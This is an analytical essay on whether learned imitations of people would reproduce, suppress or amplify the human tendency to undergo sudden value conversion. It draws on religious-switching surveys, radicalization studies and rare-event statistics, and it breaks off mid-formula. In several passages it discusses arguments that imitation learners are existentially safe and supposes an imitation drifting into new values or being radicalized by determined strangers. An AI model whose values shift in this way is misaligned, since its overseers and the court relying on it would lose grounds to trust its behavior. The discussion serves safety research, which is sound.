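# Would learned imitations of people inherit the human tendency to convert?

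## What a human imitation is, and what it would mean for one to convert

A human imitation is a computer system that learns from records of what people did and then acts as those people would. Chatbots that play a particular person are crude examples. Some AI safety researchers have proposed far more faithful ones, reasoning that a machine that behaves like a decent person should be about as safe as a decent person. But people's values sometimes change. Some people gain or lose a religious faith, some join an armed movement, and some care about different things after their first year as parents. It is disputed whether a system that learned to act like people would also learn this tendency to change, and how strongly.

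Suppose a judge lets a laboratory record everything she reads, hears, types and says for ten years. The laboratory trains a system on the record until nobody who knows her can tell its messages from hers, then has it work for years on cases she never saw. Her colleagues trust the imitation because they trust her. She never changed her mind about anything fundamental in the ten recorded years, but she might have in the eleventh. Could the imitation also change its mind about something fundamental, and would it be more likely to do so than she was?

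### Learning to act like someone

The laboratory uses imitation learning, and the judge is the demonstrator, the person whose behavior the system copies. Each moment in the record has a history *h*, which is everything she had seen and done up to then, and an action *a*, which she took next. The system takes in the history and puts out a probability for every possible next action, written π(*a* | *h*). Training adjusts the system to give more probability to the actions she took, by making the sum of −log π(*a* | *h*) over the whole record as small as it can. A confident wrong prediction adds a large amount to this sum. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for physical systems such as robots, gives this as the objective of behavior cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning. A lot of machine learning also imitates people. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed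 out in *How common is imitation?* (2016) that translation systems copy human translators and object recognizers copy human labelers.

The system outputs a probability for each possible action, which matters a lot for rare events. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that tries to choose actions with the same probabilities as the demonstrator. Their toy example is a travel agent with fussy clients. Suppose one client wants a restaurant with a Michelin star two nights in three. A good imitator would recommend starred restaurants at that rate. An imitator that always picked the likelier option would recommend them every night, and the client would eventually notice and quit. Similarly, if certain news would give the judge a one in a thousand chance of leaving the bench for a convent, a perfect imitation would have the same chance.

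In the mathematics that Cohen and colleagues use, a policy (the rule that assigns probabilities to actions) takes the entire history as its input, so it may respond differently late in a life than early on. A person who converts is therefore still following the same policy, which already specified how likely her new actions would be after that history. Anyone who copied the policy perfectly would also have copied the conversion. The dispute is therefore about imperfect imitations, which are the only kind anyone knows how to build.

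The nearest thing to a human imitation available today is a language model playing a persona. The model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text by many different people. A developer then writes a description of one person, the persona, and tells the model to answer as that person would. This description goes into the model's context, which is the text the model uses to produce its next output. The imitation is rough because only a few pages of context narrow the model from all those writers to one person.

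To test how closely simulations can match real people, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 American adults for two hours each and built a simulation of each one. The participants answered the test questions twice, two weeks apart, because people don't always give the same answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports the results as a fraction of this self-agreement, so 1.0 means the simulation predicts a person's answers as well as their own earlier answers do. The interview-based simulations scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and 0.66 in economic games. Simulations given only demographic facts scored 0.74 on the survey.

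Those numbers are respectable, but we can learn little about conversion from them. The two sessions were only two weeks apart, and the scoring counts any change of answer between them as unreliability, so a participant who converted to a religion in that time would have been scored as inconsistent.

A model can also score well on average while capturing little about the individual. In many of the set-ups that *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) examined, models' predictions of personality scores stayed close to what they would have predicted for people in general. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), 46 participants completed an interview and then responded to 25 dilemmas. The interviews gave the model information about their traits but not about how they decide. Follow-up questions adapted to each person improved the personality estimates but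 not the predicted decisions. This limitation matters for simulating a conversion, which shows mostly in decisions.

Other work starts from recorded behavior, which is closer to the judge's case. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) compares predicted computer actions with what the user actually did. In one example, the user switches between a cricket match and the charts of a machine-learning project. The prediction correctly includes the switching, but it then has the user reading YouTube comments, which didn't happen.

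### What counts as a conversion

The kind of conversion that matters for imitations is a sudden, large and lasting change in what a person values or lives by. It need not involve religion. The psychologist William James illustrates this in the lecture *The Divided Self, and the Process of Its Unification* with the story of a young man who had squandered his inheritance and left the house meaning to kill himself. The man stopped on a hill above the estates he had lost, sat there for hours, and got up determined to own them again. He began by shoveling coal for pennies and died a miser worth £60,000.

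In *The Varieties of Religious Experience*, James described the mind as groups of ideas, each with its own aims and power to excite. He called the group a person mostly acts from "the habitual centre of his personal energy". In a conversion, ideas once at the edge move to the centre and stay there. A president on a camping trip also swaps one whole system of ideas for another, but nobody calls this a transformation because the change reverses when he goes back to work. James thought that the old arrangement often weakens unnoticed until a shock brings it down. He also admitted that psychology could not fully explain why a given person converts on a given day.

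The philosopher L. A. Paul studied similar events as a problem about choice. Some experiences teach a person what nothing else could; the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of tasting durian. Some also change the person's core preferences. Paul's model case is having a child, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, nobody can anticipate what becoming a parent will be like. If that's right, the laboratory can't fill the gap in its record by asking the judge how she would change, because she doesn't know either.

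Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, argue that many transformative experiences build up gradually. A student radical who turns into a conservative over thirty years has changed as much as many converts, but such gradual change is drift. *Big Decisions* (2017), a philosophical essay on the limits of decision theory, also treats converting and drifting as separate. The practical difference is that a conversion has a date. An Oxford graduate whom James quotes in the lecture *Conversion* dated his to three in the afternoon on July 13, 1886. The border is blurry, since a dated crisis can follow years of quiet preparation, but the two call for different evidence. Drift leaves many small steps in the record that a learner might pick up. A conversion may leave one large step, and a record of ten years of one judge's life may not contain any.

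A changed opinion on a single question is a much smaller change than conversion. The judge might read a study and decide that long sentences deter fewer burglars than she had thought, but still care about all the same things. Researchers measure this kind of change as a belief update, the difference between a person's stated position before and after a message or conversation. The interview and questionnaire studies described above did not measure belief updates; they checked whether a simulation gives the same answers as the person. Belief updates bear on conversion only to the extent that the two occur together, and James's picture gives some reason to doubt that they do, because ideas at the edge of a mind can change a great deal while the centre stays the same.

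### Comparing the imitation with the person

The simplest way to compare an imitation with the person it imitates is by conversion rate, the probability of converting per year of lived or simulated time, given the circumstances. Suppose the judge's rate in some circumstances is one in a thousand. An imitation *reproduces* her tendency if it has the same rate under the same inputs, *suppresses* it if its rate is one in ten thousand, and *amplifies* it if its rate is one in a hundred.

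The phrase "under the same inputs" matters because an imitation can share a person's disposition to convert and still never meet the trigger. *Conversion* tells the story of Alphonse Ratisbonne, an irreligious French Jew who visited Rome in 1842. A Catholic acquaintance there talked him into wearing a religious medal, more or less as a joke. Some days later the acquaintance had an errand at a church and asked him to wait in the carriage. Ratisbonne wandered inside instead, had a vision of the Virgin Mary, and became a priest. An imitation of Ratisbonne that was accurate in every respect except that it stayed in the carriage would never convert, yet its disposition to convert would be exactly his. More generally, Cohen and colleagues note that one mistake by an imitator can lead to completely different events. An experimenter who wants to measure the disposition therefore has to give the person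 and the imitation the same history. If each goes its own way, the experiment measures the disposition mixed up with all the small choices that lead towards a trigger or away from it.

Even if the judge and her imitation have the same history, comparing their average rates of conversion isn't enough. What triggers conversion also has to be compared, because equal averages can hide different rates in particular circumstances. In an invented example, the judge is bereaved one year in ten. She has a 5 percent chance of converting in such a year and practically none in other years, so her average is 0.5 percent a year. Her imitation, given the same life, is unmoved by bereavement, but it has a 5 percent chance of converting in any year when a determined stranger argues with it for weeks. That also happens one year in ten, so its average is also 0.5 percent. If the court then has it answer letters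 from determined strangers, its rate rises to 5 percent every year, while hers in the same job would be close to zero.

Conversions also differ in how much they change. James wrote that when one idea comes alive, everything else has to rearrange itself around it. An imitation might announce a new faith and go on writing the same judgments as before. Or it might adopt, all at once, every opinion that writers tend to attribute to converts of that kind, including several the judge would have found silly. A researcher who only counted announcements would score the two alike. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* found a pull towards the generic person, which is some reason to take the second possibility seriously, although it used personality questionnaires and did not test anything like a change of faith.

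Current systems probably differ most from people in how long a conversion lasts. Human conversions tend to last. In the one small survey James knew of, only six converts in a hundred had abandoned the faith. When a conversation changes what a language model says in its persona, the change normally exists only in the context, so deleting the conversation restores the old persona. A system that carried its whole history forward could keep the change, and so could one whose developers went on training it on its own output. It also matters when the researcher checks, because an early lapse may not last. The Oxford graduate came home drunk the day after his conversion, and his sister concluded that he had already fallen away, but by his own account he then gave up drink for good.

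### Why proponents of imitation need an answer

The case for imitation as a safe kind of AI rests on how people behave. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they did. A system that seized control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human, they argue, whereas an advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well. They also rebut six opposing arguments, most of which involve a hidden process inside the system taking over its behavior.

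Conversion is a different kind of worry, because the imitation changes its values by copying people well, even if nothing goes wrong inside the system. This may not matter much for the claim about extinction, since most conversions take a person from one set of human values to another, and a judge who becomes a nun threatens nobody. But it weakens the inference from trusting a person to trusting her imitation. Any court using the imitation would rely on that inference, as would any laboratory tempted by the 2019 proposal in *Just Imitate Humans?*. If the imitation reproduces her tendency to convert, it deserves only as much trust as she would after the same amount of experience in the same circumstances. If it suppresses the tendency, it is steadier than she is but misses changes for the better. Such an imitation of the Oxford graduate would have gone on drinking. If it amplifies the tendency,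 her good character is weak evidence of how the imitation will behave in its tenth year.

Amplification would also make the narrower claim harder to defend, since an imitation that converts often has more chances to end up among the very few. Cohen and Hutter's argument suggests a reply: a system that changed its values more easily than people do would be distinguishable from people, and training pushes against whatever makes an imitation distinguishable. That seems right wherever the record shows the difference. But the judge's record covers ten years and contains no conversions, as we would expect whether her true rate was one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

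## How often people convert, and what gets recorded

Nobody keeps a register of conversions, so the nearest substitute is survey data on people who have changed religion. *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?* (Alper, Tevington and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of 36,908 American adults that the Pew Research Center, a polling organization, ran in 2023 and 2024. Pew asked people which religion they grew up in and which they have now, and counted anyone who gave two different answers as having switched. By that count, 35 percent of American adults have switched. Twenty percent of all adults grew up with a religion and now have none, 10 percent moved from one religion to another, and 3 percent grew up without a religion and now have one.

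In a follow-up survey of 8,937 adults in May 2025, 46 percent of switchers said they had switched as children or teenagers, and 85 percent had done so by age 30. Combining the two surveys gives a rough yearly rate of switching for each stage of life.

| Age at switching | Share of switchers | Share of all adults | Rough rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 46% | 16% | 0.9% |
| 18 to 29 | 39% | 14% | 1.1% |
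| 30 and over | 15% | 5% | 0.25% |

The last row assumes that the average adult in the survey has lived about twenty years since turning 30.

These rates overstate conversion because they include people who drifted away from a religion. Among people who had left their childhood religion, 38 percent said gradually drifting away was an extremely or very important reason. Pew Research Center (2025) avoids the word "conversion" because people move in every direction, often without any ritual. People who took up a different religion are probably closer to converts, and 48 percent of them said feeling called to the new faith was an important reason for leaving the old one. This whole group makes up about 5 percent of American adults. Spread over the 45 or 50 years the average adult has lived, that is about one in a thousand per year.

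That figure could easily be several times too high or too low. It includes some people who felt called for years before acting, so their change wasn't sudden. But Pew doesn't count moves between Protestant denominations, and it would also miss a lapsed Methodist who has an overwhelming experience at a revival meeting and goes back to the Methodist church. *The Convert as a Social Type* (Snow and Machalek, 1983) would count the lapsed Methodist, because it treats a person as a convert when one way of seeing the world comes to govern their whole life, even if they had vaguely believed in it all along. So the judge's invented rate of one in a thousand is plausible for an American adult, though perhaps a little high for one over 30.

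The research that best fits the definition gives no rate of conversion. The psychologists Miller and C'de Baca, in *Quantum Change*, asked in a local newspaper for stories of unexpected personal transformation and received many replies. They interviewed 55 people, on average eleven years after the event. The changes had taken minutes or hours, were often not religious, and had reordered what these people valued. When the researchers followed up ten years later, the changes had lasted. But a newspaper request can't show how many readers had nothing to report. Miller, in *Featured Research*, calls such changes "not really all that uncommon", which is an impression rather than a count. Counting them would also require a consistent definition, which Ilivitsky, in *Making sense of sudden personal transformation*, did not find in the psychological literature.

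### Who converts, and when

The average of one in a thousand covers people with very different chances of converting. In Pew's data, the switching rate falls by about three quarters after age 30. It also differs between generations. Among Americans who grew up in a religion, 45 percent of those under 30 have already left it, compared with about a quarter of those over 65, who have had at least 35 more years to leave. Some of the older group may have left and come back, which Pew's two questions can't detect, but many would have to have done so to close that gap. It is more likely that young Americans now leave faster than their grandparents did, so a record of one generation would be a poor guide to another.

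Switching rates also vary with upbringing. In the same data, 82 percent of people from highly religious households still had their childhood religion, compared with 47 percent of people from the least religious ones. Among Americans, 18 percent of those raised Hindu and 55 percent of those raised Buddhist have switched. Rates differ by country too. In a Pew study of 36 countries, reported by The Washington Times (2025), half of South Korean adults had left their childhood faith. The American figure in that study was just under 30 percent, several points below the 35 percent above, so estimates for the same country vary between surveys.

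Crisis also seems to matter, although nobody has measured by how much. *Leaving 'bah humbug' behind* (Peat, 2022) reports that half of the people Miller interviewed were in one of the worst situations of their lives when they changed. That figure alone doesn't give the chance of converting in a crisis, which also depends on how many people go through such a crisis and don't change.

We do have the missing number for social pressure. In the 1970s many British and American parents believed that the Unification Church, a Korean movement whose members the press called Moonies, was brainwashing their children. Barker tested this by following more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979 (*Stepping out of the ivory tower*, 2011). Ninety percent did not join, and most of those who joined left of their own accord within two years. A review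 of her work in The Spectator (1984) reported that 10 percent joined for more than a week and 4 percent were full-time members two years later.

Barker concluded that the church's methods were neither irresistible nor irreversible, which seems right. But 10 percent from a single workshop is very high compared with 1 percent a year. The guests were unusual, since each had already met a missionary, listened, and agreed to give up a weekend. About a hundred people joined through these workshops that year in a country of some 56 million, or about two per million. A workshop guest was therefore about fifty thousand times as likely to join as a random Briton. An imitation with an accurate average rate could be wrong by a similar factor about any given person in any given week.

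Among people who get as far as a workshop, ties to outsiders may determine who stays. *Psychological induction into the large-group* (Galanter, 1980) tested 104 potential American recruits to the same church during a 21-day series of workshops. After the first two days 71 percent dropped out, and they liked the group less and believed less of its creed than those who continued. Nine percent eventually joined. They believed no more than the late dropouts and felt no closer to the group, but they had weaker personal ties outside it. This is thin evidence, because 9 percent of 104 is only nine or ten people, but it agrees with work on the American branch of Nichiren Shoshu, a Japanese Buddhist group. *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (Snow and Phillips) checked seven conditions that earlier sociologists had thought necessary for conversion. *What Have We Learned from Process Models* (Greil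 and Rudy) summarizes the result: only intensive contact with existing converts seemed essential. Snow and Phillips also expected the process to vary with how demanding a group is, and Nichiren Shoshu did not require its members to live together.

If outside ties protect people from converting, then the judge's husband and old friends are part of the reason she hasn't. An imitation of her that spends its days answering letters doesn't see them, so it would lack that protection.

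### How few people take up extremist ideas

Radicalization is the kind of conversion that would worry a court most, and contact with extremist ideas is far more common than adopting them. In *The Base Rate Study*, 22.6 percent of a general population sample said they knew of someone else's extremist ideology. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube videos* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) combined a 2020 survey of 1,181 Americans with data on what they watched. Dartmouth's *Subscriptions Drive Views of Extremist Videos on YouTube* (2023) reports that 6 percent of those who shared their browsing data watched a video from an extremist channel. Most viewers already subscribed to the kind of channel they watched, and viewing was concentrated among people who had previously scored high on racial and gender resentment.

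The same holds for material that promotes violence. Schumann, Clemmow and colleagues (2024), in *Distinct patterns of incidental exposure to and active selection of radicalizing information*, surveyed 1,495 British adults. About 14 percent had searched online for content supporting violence for political, religious or social goals, and 2 percent had looked for information on using weapons or making bombs for such goals. People who often came across violent material by accident but rarely looked for it approved of violence less than people who looked for it even moderately often. The study surveyed people only once, so it can't show whether seeking the material changed them or whether they had already changed. Experiments avoid this problem. *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?*, a review of 53 studies, includes four experiments, which point to a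 small increase in risk from a single exposure.

None of these studies followed people up to the moment they joined something. *Stranger Danger!* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) came closer by studying three forums that the discussion site Reddit later banned: r/Incels, for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate; r/GenderCritical, for feminists hostile to the inclusion of trans women; and r/The_Donald, for supporters of Donald Trump. Members of these forums sometimes replied to strangers elsewhere on Reddit. The researchers matched strangers who got such a reply with similar users who didn't, and checked who posted in the member's forum over the next eight weeks. A reply raised the chance of posting there by 4.2 percentage points for r/Incels, 2.4 for r/GenderCritical and 2.2 for r/The_Donald.

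"Joining" here means posting once. Of the people who ever commented on r/Incels, about 22 percent made more than five comments, and on r/The_Donald about 15 percent did. If newcomers who joined after getting a reply persisted at those rates, a reply turned about one stranger in a hundred into a regular on r/Incels, and about one in three hundred on r/The_Donald. Even a regular may just enjoy the arguments without having converted. These figures can't be scaled up to a full year, because the effect peaked in the second week and then faded.

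The averages again combine very different effects. For r/Incels, replies in one band of right-leaning forums raised the chance by about 15 points, while replies in the most left-leaning forums lowered it. The size of the effect is also uncertain. When Russo and colleagues compared only comments that consisted of the same link, the effect for the three forums together was 1.3 points.

### What makes conversion look more common than it is

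All these figures come from researchers who sought out people who did not convert. Ordinary text mostly leaves those people out. Someone who spent a dull weekend with the Unification Church in 1979 and went home had little reason to write about it, while someone who joined might talk about that weekend for years. Snow, who spent a year and a half among Nichiren Shoshu members, found that converts announced their new identity in nearly every situation. One couple complained that their son related almost everything they said to karma or chanting.

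A little arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Suppose a fraction *r* of some group converts, and each convert writes *k* times as many texts about the experience as each person who didn't convert. Converts then write this share of the texts:

*rk* / (*rk* + 1 − *r*)

Nobody has measured *k*, so this example uses 20. If 1 percent of the group converts, converts write 17 percent of the texts. If the share is 10 percent, Barker's figure, they write 69 percent, and a reader who treated each text as one person would conclude that about two in three workshop guests join. The exaggeration approaches a factor of 20 as conversion becomes rarer.

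The factor also varies by trigger. Most bereaved people leave some trace of their grief in letters and death notices, whether or not it changes them, so *k* for bereavement should be fairly low. It should be high for a recruitment weekend, because few people who don't join have a reason to mention it. A researcher working from text could therefore rank the triggers in the wrong order, by greatly overestimating the effect of recruitment weekends and only slightly overestimating that of bereavement.

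People also announce a conversion more readily than they report that it didn't last. Many religious groups press newcomers to declare their change publicly. Snow and Machalek cite earlier research in which many people who had professed a conversion showed little lasting change in behavior. The eighteenth-century itinerant preacher George Whitefield admitted late in life that his converts were "a rope of sand". A record that captures more of the professions than of the lapses will overstate how many conversions last.

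Press coverage of the Unification Church had the same fault on a larger scale. Barker (2018) notes in *The Unification Church* that people were more likely to count converts than defectors. Both the movement and its opponents had reasons to exaggerate its size, since the movement wanted to look successful and its opponents wanted it to look dangerous. When Barker said on the radio that the church had fewer than 150 members in Britain, many indignant listeners complained to the station. Many people at the time believed it had tens or even hundreds of thousands of members there.

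The record also understates conversion in some ways. Most of the people Miller interviewed had told nobody what had happened to them, or only one or two people. The most extreme Reddit users may disappear from the record early, since *Quantifying How Hateful Communities Radicalize Online Users* (2022) suggests that bans on individual users probably hit the worst offenders. These omissions don't cancel the exaggeration, because they concern different people. The surviving text would overrepresent recruits to movements that preach and underrepresent people who changed alone and kept quiet about it.

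### What hides the trigger

Even a perfectly representative set of conversion stories would be a poor guide to what triggers a conversion, because converts reinterpret their past. Snow and Machalek describe how events that once seemed ordinary become signs of misery or blindness, and how converts often make their old lives sound worse than they seemed at the time. A sixteen-year-old in Nichiren Shoshu recalled that before she joined she had thought only about weekends, her boyfriend and getting high. She had thought she was rather cool then, but later decided that she had been "a bum".

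Converts also come to explain everything by a single kind of cause, which the group supplies. Members of Nichiren Shoshu who used to blame their parents or society for their troubles learned to blame themselves. People who join political movements tend to shift the blame from themselves to the system. So two people who lost the same job and then converted to different movements might give opposite explanations, and neither would be good evidence of why they lost it. Snow and Machalek conclude that research relying on converts to explain the causes of conversion faces a paradox, because conversion has changed its only witnesses. McKinnon, in *The sociology of conversion narratives*, worries that sociologists have mistaken the parts of a well-made story for the stages of a real process. Cigán, in *Náboženská konverzia ako kolektívne rozpomínanie* ("Religious Conversion as Collective Remembering"),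 makes a similar point from fieldwork in one Christian congregation, where members' testimonies did more than report what had happened to them.

Barker (1986) reports in *Religious Movements* that most people's accounts of joining and leaving grow more selective as the years pass. Accounts also depend on how people left. Some parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they gave up the faith. Former members who left this way condemned their movements much more harshly than those who simply walked out. Memory can distort survey answers too. In Pew's data, 69 percent of people who remembered a mostly negative religious childhood now have no religion, compared with 10 percent of those who remembered a positive one. Alper and colleagues point out that bad experiences may drive people away, but people who leave may also come to remember their childhoods as worse.

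Notes written in the days before a conversion would settle many of these doubts, but almost nobody has them. Warburg says in *Theorising Conversion* that outside observers rarely record a conversion and that documents from the time seldom cover it. This is unsurprising, because nobody knows in advance who will convert.

Online activity is a partial exception, because the site stores each post when it happens. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people even state their opinion before anyone argues with them, though the forum deals with opinions rather than whole lives. Stored posts tend to show a longer build-up than a convert's story would. *Quantifying How Hateful Communities Radicalize Online Users* found that people who joined hateful forums were already using more hate speech than comparable users before they joined. So some conversions may seem sudden mainly because of how converts retell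 them. But the posts cover only what people did on the site. If a man first posts on r/Incels a few days after his wife leaves him, the log may contain no record of the separation.

The judge's laboratory would also have a record of Monday, so it would have far better evidence of a trigger than any sociologist of conversion has had. But at one conversion per thousand years of life, it would have to record a hundred judges for ten years each to expect a single case.

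## How a learner estimates an event it has rarely seen

Suppose the laboratory records thousands of people instead of relying on one judge, and a few of those people convert. The system then has to estimate the probability of conversion from those few cases. Say that people going through a particular upheaval, such as a divorce, convert at a true rate of 0.002 per year, about twice the rough average for American adults. Several sensible methods would estimate that rate wrongly by a factor of five or more, some too low and some too high.

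### What training rewards

Researchers call the penalty that training minimizes, minus the logarithm of the probability the system gave to what happened, the log loss. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. If an event has a true probability *p* and the system predicts *q*, the average penalty is

−*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)

which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. With enough data and a flexible enough system, log loss would therefore lead to the correct conversion rate.

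Getting a rare probability right reduces the loss very little, though. Suppose the true rate is 0.002 and the system predicts 0.001. In 500 person-years with one conversion, the error adds 0.69 nats of loss in the year of the conversion and removes 0.001 in each of the other 499. The net increase is 0.19 nats, or about 0.0004 per person-year. Predicting 0.25 instead of 0.5 for heads on a fair coin adds 0.14 nats per toss, about 370 times as much. Overestimating the conversion rate adds more loss than underestimating it by the same factor, nearly five times as much when the factor is ten. A prediction of exactly zero, however, makes the loss infinite if even one conversion occurs.

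The same training also requires the system to predict everything else a person does. Suppose the judge writes 300,000 words a year, and learning how she uses semicolons would save the system a thousandth of a nat per word. That would save 300 nats a year, about 750,000 times as much as correcting its estimate of her conversion rate.

This matters most when the system can't learn everything. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) compare a language model of limited size to someone packing a knapsack, who should take whatever is worth most for the space it fills. They mixed invented biographies into web text and trained small models on the mixture. When biographies made up 20 percent of the text, a model with 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) learned almost none of them, even though each one appeared about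 3,000 times. It began to learn them steadily only when their share passed 30 percent.

Conversions make up far less than 20 percent of any record, but the threshold falls as models grow, and today's leading models are thousands of times larger than those in the experiment. Conversions may also follow patterns, whereas birthplaces have to be memorized one by one. So a large model might well learn about conversions, but the experiment shows that a model can ignore a rare thing altogether instead of learning it slightly less well. *AdaPCLA* (2026), a method for generating artificial health records, addresses a similar problem. During training, a model raises its predicted probability of a rare diagnosis only when that diagnosis occurs, and the adjustments for common diagnoses can swamp these few increases. The method temporarily moves the predictions for rare diagnoses into a range where each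 occurrence has more effect.

Training gives a language model far more feedback on what people do after converting than on how often they convert. If a person writes another 300,000 words in the year after converting, every one of those words tests the model's predictions about converts. The model could therefore become very good at imitating a convert while still estimating poorly how often people convert.

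### A hundred person-years of one trigger

Suppose the record contains 100 person-years of divorce. The chance that none of them includes a conversion is 0.998 to the power of 100, or about 0.82. So the laboratory's record will most likely show no cases of divorce leading to conversion.

Predicting the observed frequency, which is zero, minimizes log loss on those 100 years alone. An imitation built this way would suppress the tendency completely. Laplace's rule avoids estimates of zero by adding one imaginary year with a conversion and one without. That gives 1/102, nearly five times the true rate, so an imitation that used this rule would amplify the tendency.

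In the remaining 18 percent of cases, the record contains at least one conversion, so the observed frequency is at least 0.01, five times the true rate. With 100 person-years, the observed frequency can only be 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, so it is always wrong for this trigger, although it is correct on average. An imitation that used observed frequencies for hundreds of triggers could therefore have almost exactly the right overall conversion rate while being wrong about every trigger. It would never convert in response to most of them and would convert far too often in response to a few, depending on who happened to convert during the recording.

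Another option is to pool all the triggers. If the record covers 100 triggers with 100 person-years each, it should contain about 20 conversions, and the pooled rate will be close to 0.2 percent, which is right for divorce. But suppose one trigger, say weeks of argument with a determined recruiter, has a true rate of 5 percent, and the other 99 have rates of about 0.15 percent. The average is still 0.2 percent, so pooling underestimates the recruiter's rate by a factor of 25.

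Statisticians usually compromise by partially pooling the data. They might count the evidence from other triggers as 500 person-years with one conversion, then add the 100 person-years of data on divorce.

| Rule | No conversion in the record (82% of cases) | One conversion (16% of cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0 | 0.010 |
| Laplace's rule | 0.0098 | 0.0196 |
| Full pooling | 0.002 | 0.002 |
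| Partial pooling | 0.0017 | 0.0033 |

Partial pooling works well for divorce. For the recruiter, it is better than full pooling but still poor. With five conversions in 100 years, it gives 6/600, or 1 percent, which is a fifth of the true rate. Neural networks probably behave like something between these rules, since they tend to give similar predictions for similar histories. Which histories count as similar depends on what the network learned from the rest of the record, and engineers don't set it directly.

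### Triggers that never came up

Some triggers won't be in the record at all. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, published a way to estimate their combined probability. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines the missing mass as the probability that the next draw will be something absent from the sample, and the Good-Turing estimate of it as the fraction of the sample made up of items that occurred exactly once.

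If the laboratory collects 1,000 conversions, lists the trigger of each, and finds that 200 of those triggers occur only once, it can estimate that 20 percent of future conversions will have a trigger that isn't on the list. The estimate comes from treating one of the 1,000, picked at random, as if it were the next conversion. Its trigger is missing from the other 999 only if that trigger occurred once, and the chance of that is 200 in 1,000.

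The estimate needs a lot of data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound under which 1,000 independent draws give an estimate within about 16 percentage points of the true figure, with 95 percent confidence. With 55 draws, the number of people Miller and C'de Baca interviewed, the margin is about 70 points, which makes the estimate nearly useless. Those 55 people also weren't a random sample, because they had answered a newspaper request.

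More data may shrink the missing mass only slowly. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) derives the rate for items whose frequencies follow a power law, where the *i*th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^α. The share of one-off items in a large sample of size *m* is then proportional to *m*^(1/α − 1). If α is 1.5, about the value measured for words in computer code, ten times as much data cuts the share by more than half. If α is 1.1, about the value for a collection of stories, it cuts the share by only a fifth. Nobody has measured α for the triggers of conversion, but if many of them are as odd as Ratisbonne's joke medal, it is probably closer to 1.1.

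Good-Turing also gives only the total probability of the unseen triggers. It doesn't identify them or give a rate for any one of them, so an imitation that meets one has to guess from whatever seems similar, unless its designers let it ask a human.

### Which way learned systems err

The arithmetic allows errors in both directions, and experiments have found both. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) tested how well language models estimate the probability of rare sentences. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they trained one model on English and treated its output as a separate language, in which they could compute every probability exactly. They then trained new models on a million sentences of this language and tested them on 500,000 others. The new models underestimated the probability of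 the test sentences, by more when the sentence was rarer. More training data reduced the error but didn't remove it.

Some of the missing probability went to garbled sentences that the language would almost never produce. If imitations of people behave similarly, an imitation of the judge would underestimate the probability of each conversion she might really undergo and overestimate the probability of strange changes that no judge would undergo. Its total rate of sudden change could then be too low, too high or about right.

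Systems that learn to drive by imitating people can crash more often than people do, even though human drivers crash only about once per million miles and recordings of traffic therefore contain almost no crashes. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) describes an imitation of traffic at a Michigan roundabout that was accurate in normal driving but crashed far too often. It had learned little about near misses, so it handled them badly. The researchers added a component that steers cars out of most dangerous situations, and they adjusted the proportion it lets through to match real crash statistics. The corrected simulation had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometers, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout.

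That is an excellent match, but the researchers could achieve it only because they already knew the real crash rate from police reports. Nobody has such a figure for the judge. Collisions are still a problem in newer simulators. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) reports scores between 24 and 37 for six earlier systems on a collision measure where lower is better, and 8 for its own system.

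The two kinds of error probably have different causes. A small slip can make a driver crash, so an imitation that makes extra slips will crash more. A rare but well-formed sentence needs many particular words in the right order, and slips rarely produce one. A conversion could resemble either the crash or the sentence. An imitation is unlikely to produce by accident someone like James's miser, who planned to win back the estates. But an imitation of the judge might accidentally write in a message that her work has lost its meaning, and it would then continue as though she had meant it.

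In one case, a model has also come close to reproducing real rates. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained Delphi-2M, a model built much like a small language model, on the dated diagnoses of about 400,000 people in Britain. It uses a person's history to predict their rate of each of more than 1,000 diseases. The researchers gave it the records up to age 60 of some 63,600 people it hadn't trained on and had it generate the rest of each record. The generated disease rates at ages 70 to 75 closely matched the real ones. They also differed between heavy and light smokers roughly as the real rates did.

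The model was much less accurate about individuals. In the first simulated year, about 17 percent of the generated diagnoses were correct, compared with 12 or 13 percent for predictions from age and sex alone. An imitation could similarly match a whole population's conversion rate but predict poorly who would convert. Delphi-2M also learned from unusually good data, in which doctors had dated every diagnosis and people without a disease were included. To compile conversion data of that quality, someone would have to follow hundreds of thousands of people, whether or not they converted.

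### How sampling changes the rate

Even perfect estimates don't guarantee the right behavior, because a separate rule picks an action from the probabilities. The simplest rule is plain sampling, which takes each action as often as its probability indicates. Many systems instead use a setting called temperature, written *T*. For a yes-or-no choice where "yes" has probability *q*, the new probability of "yes" is

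*q*^(1/*T*) / (*q*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *q*)^(1/*T*))

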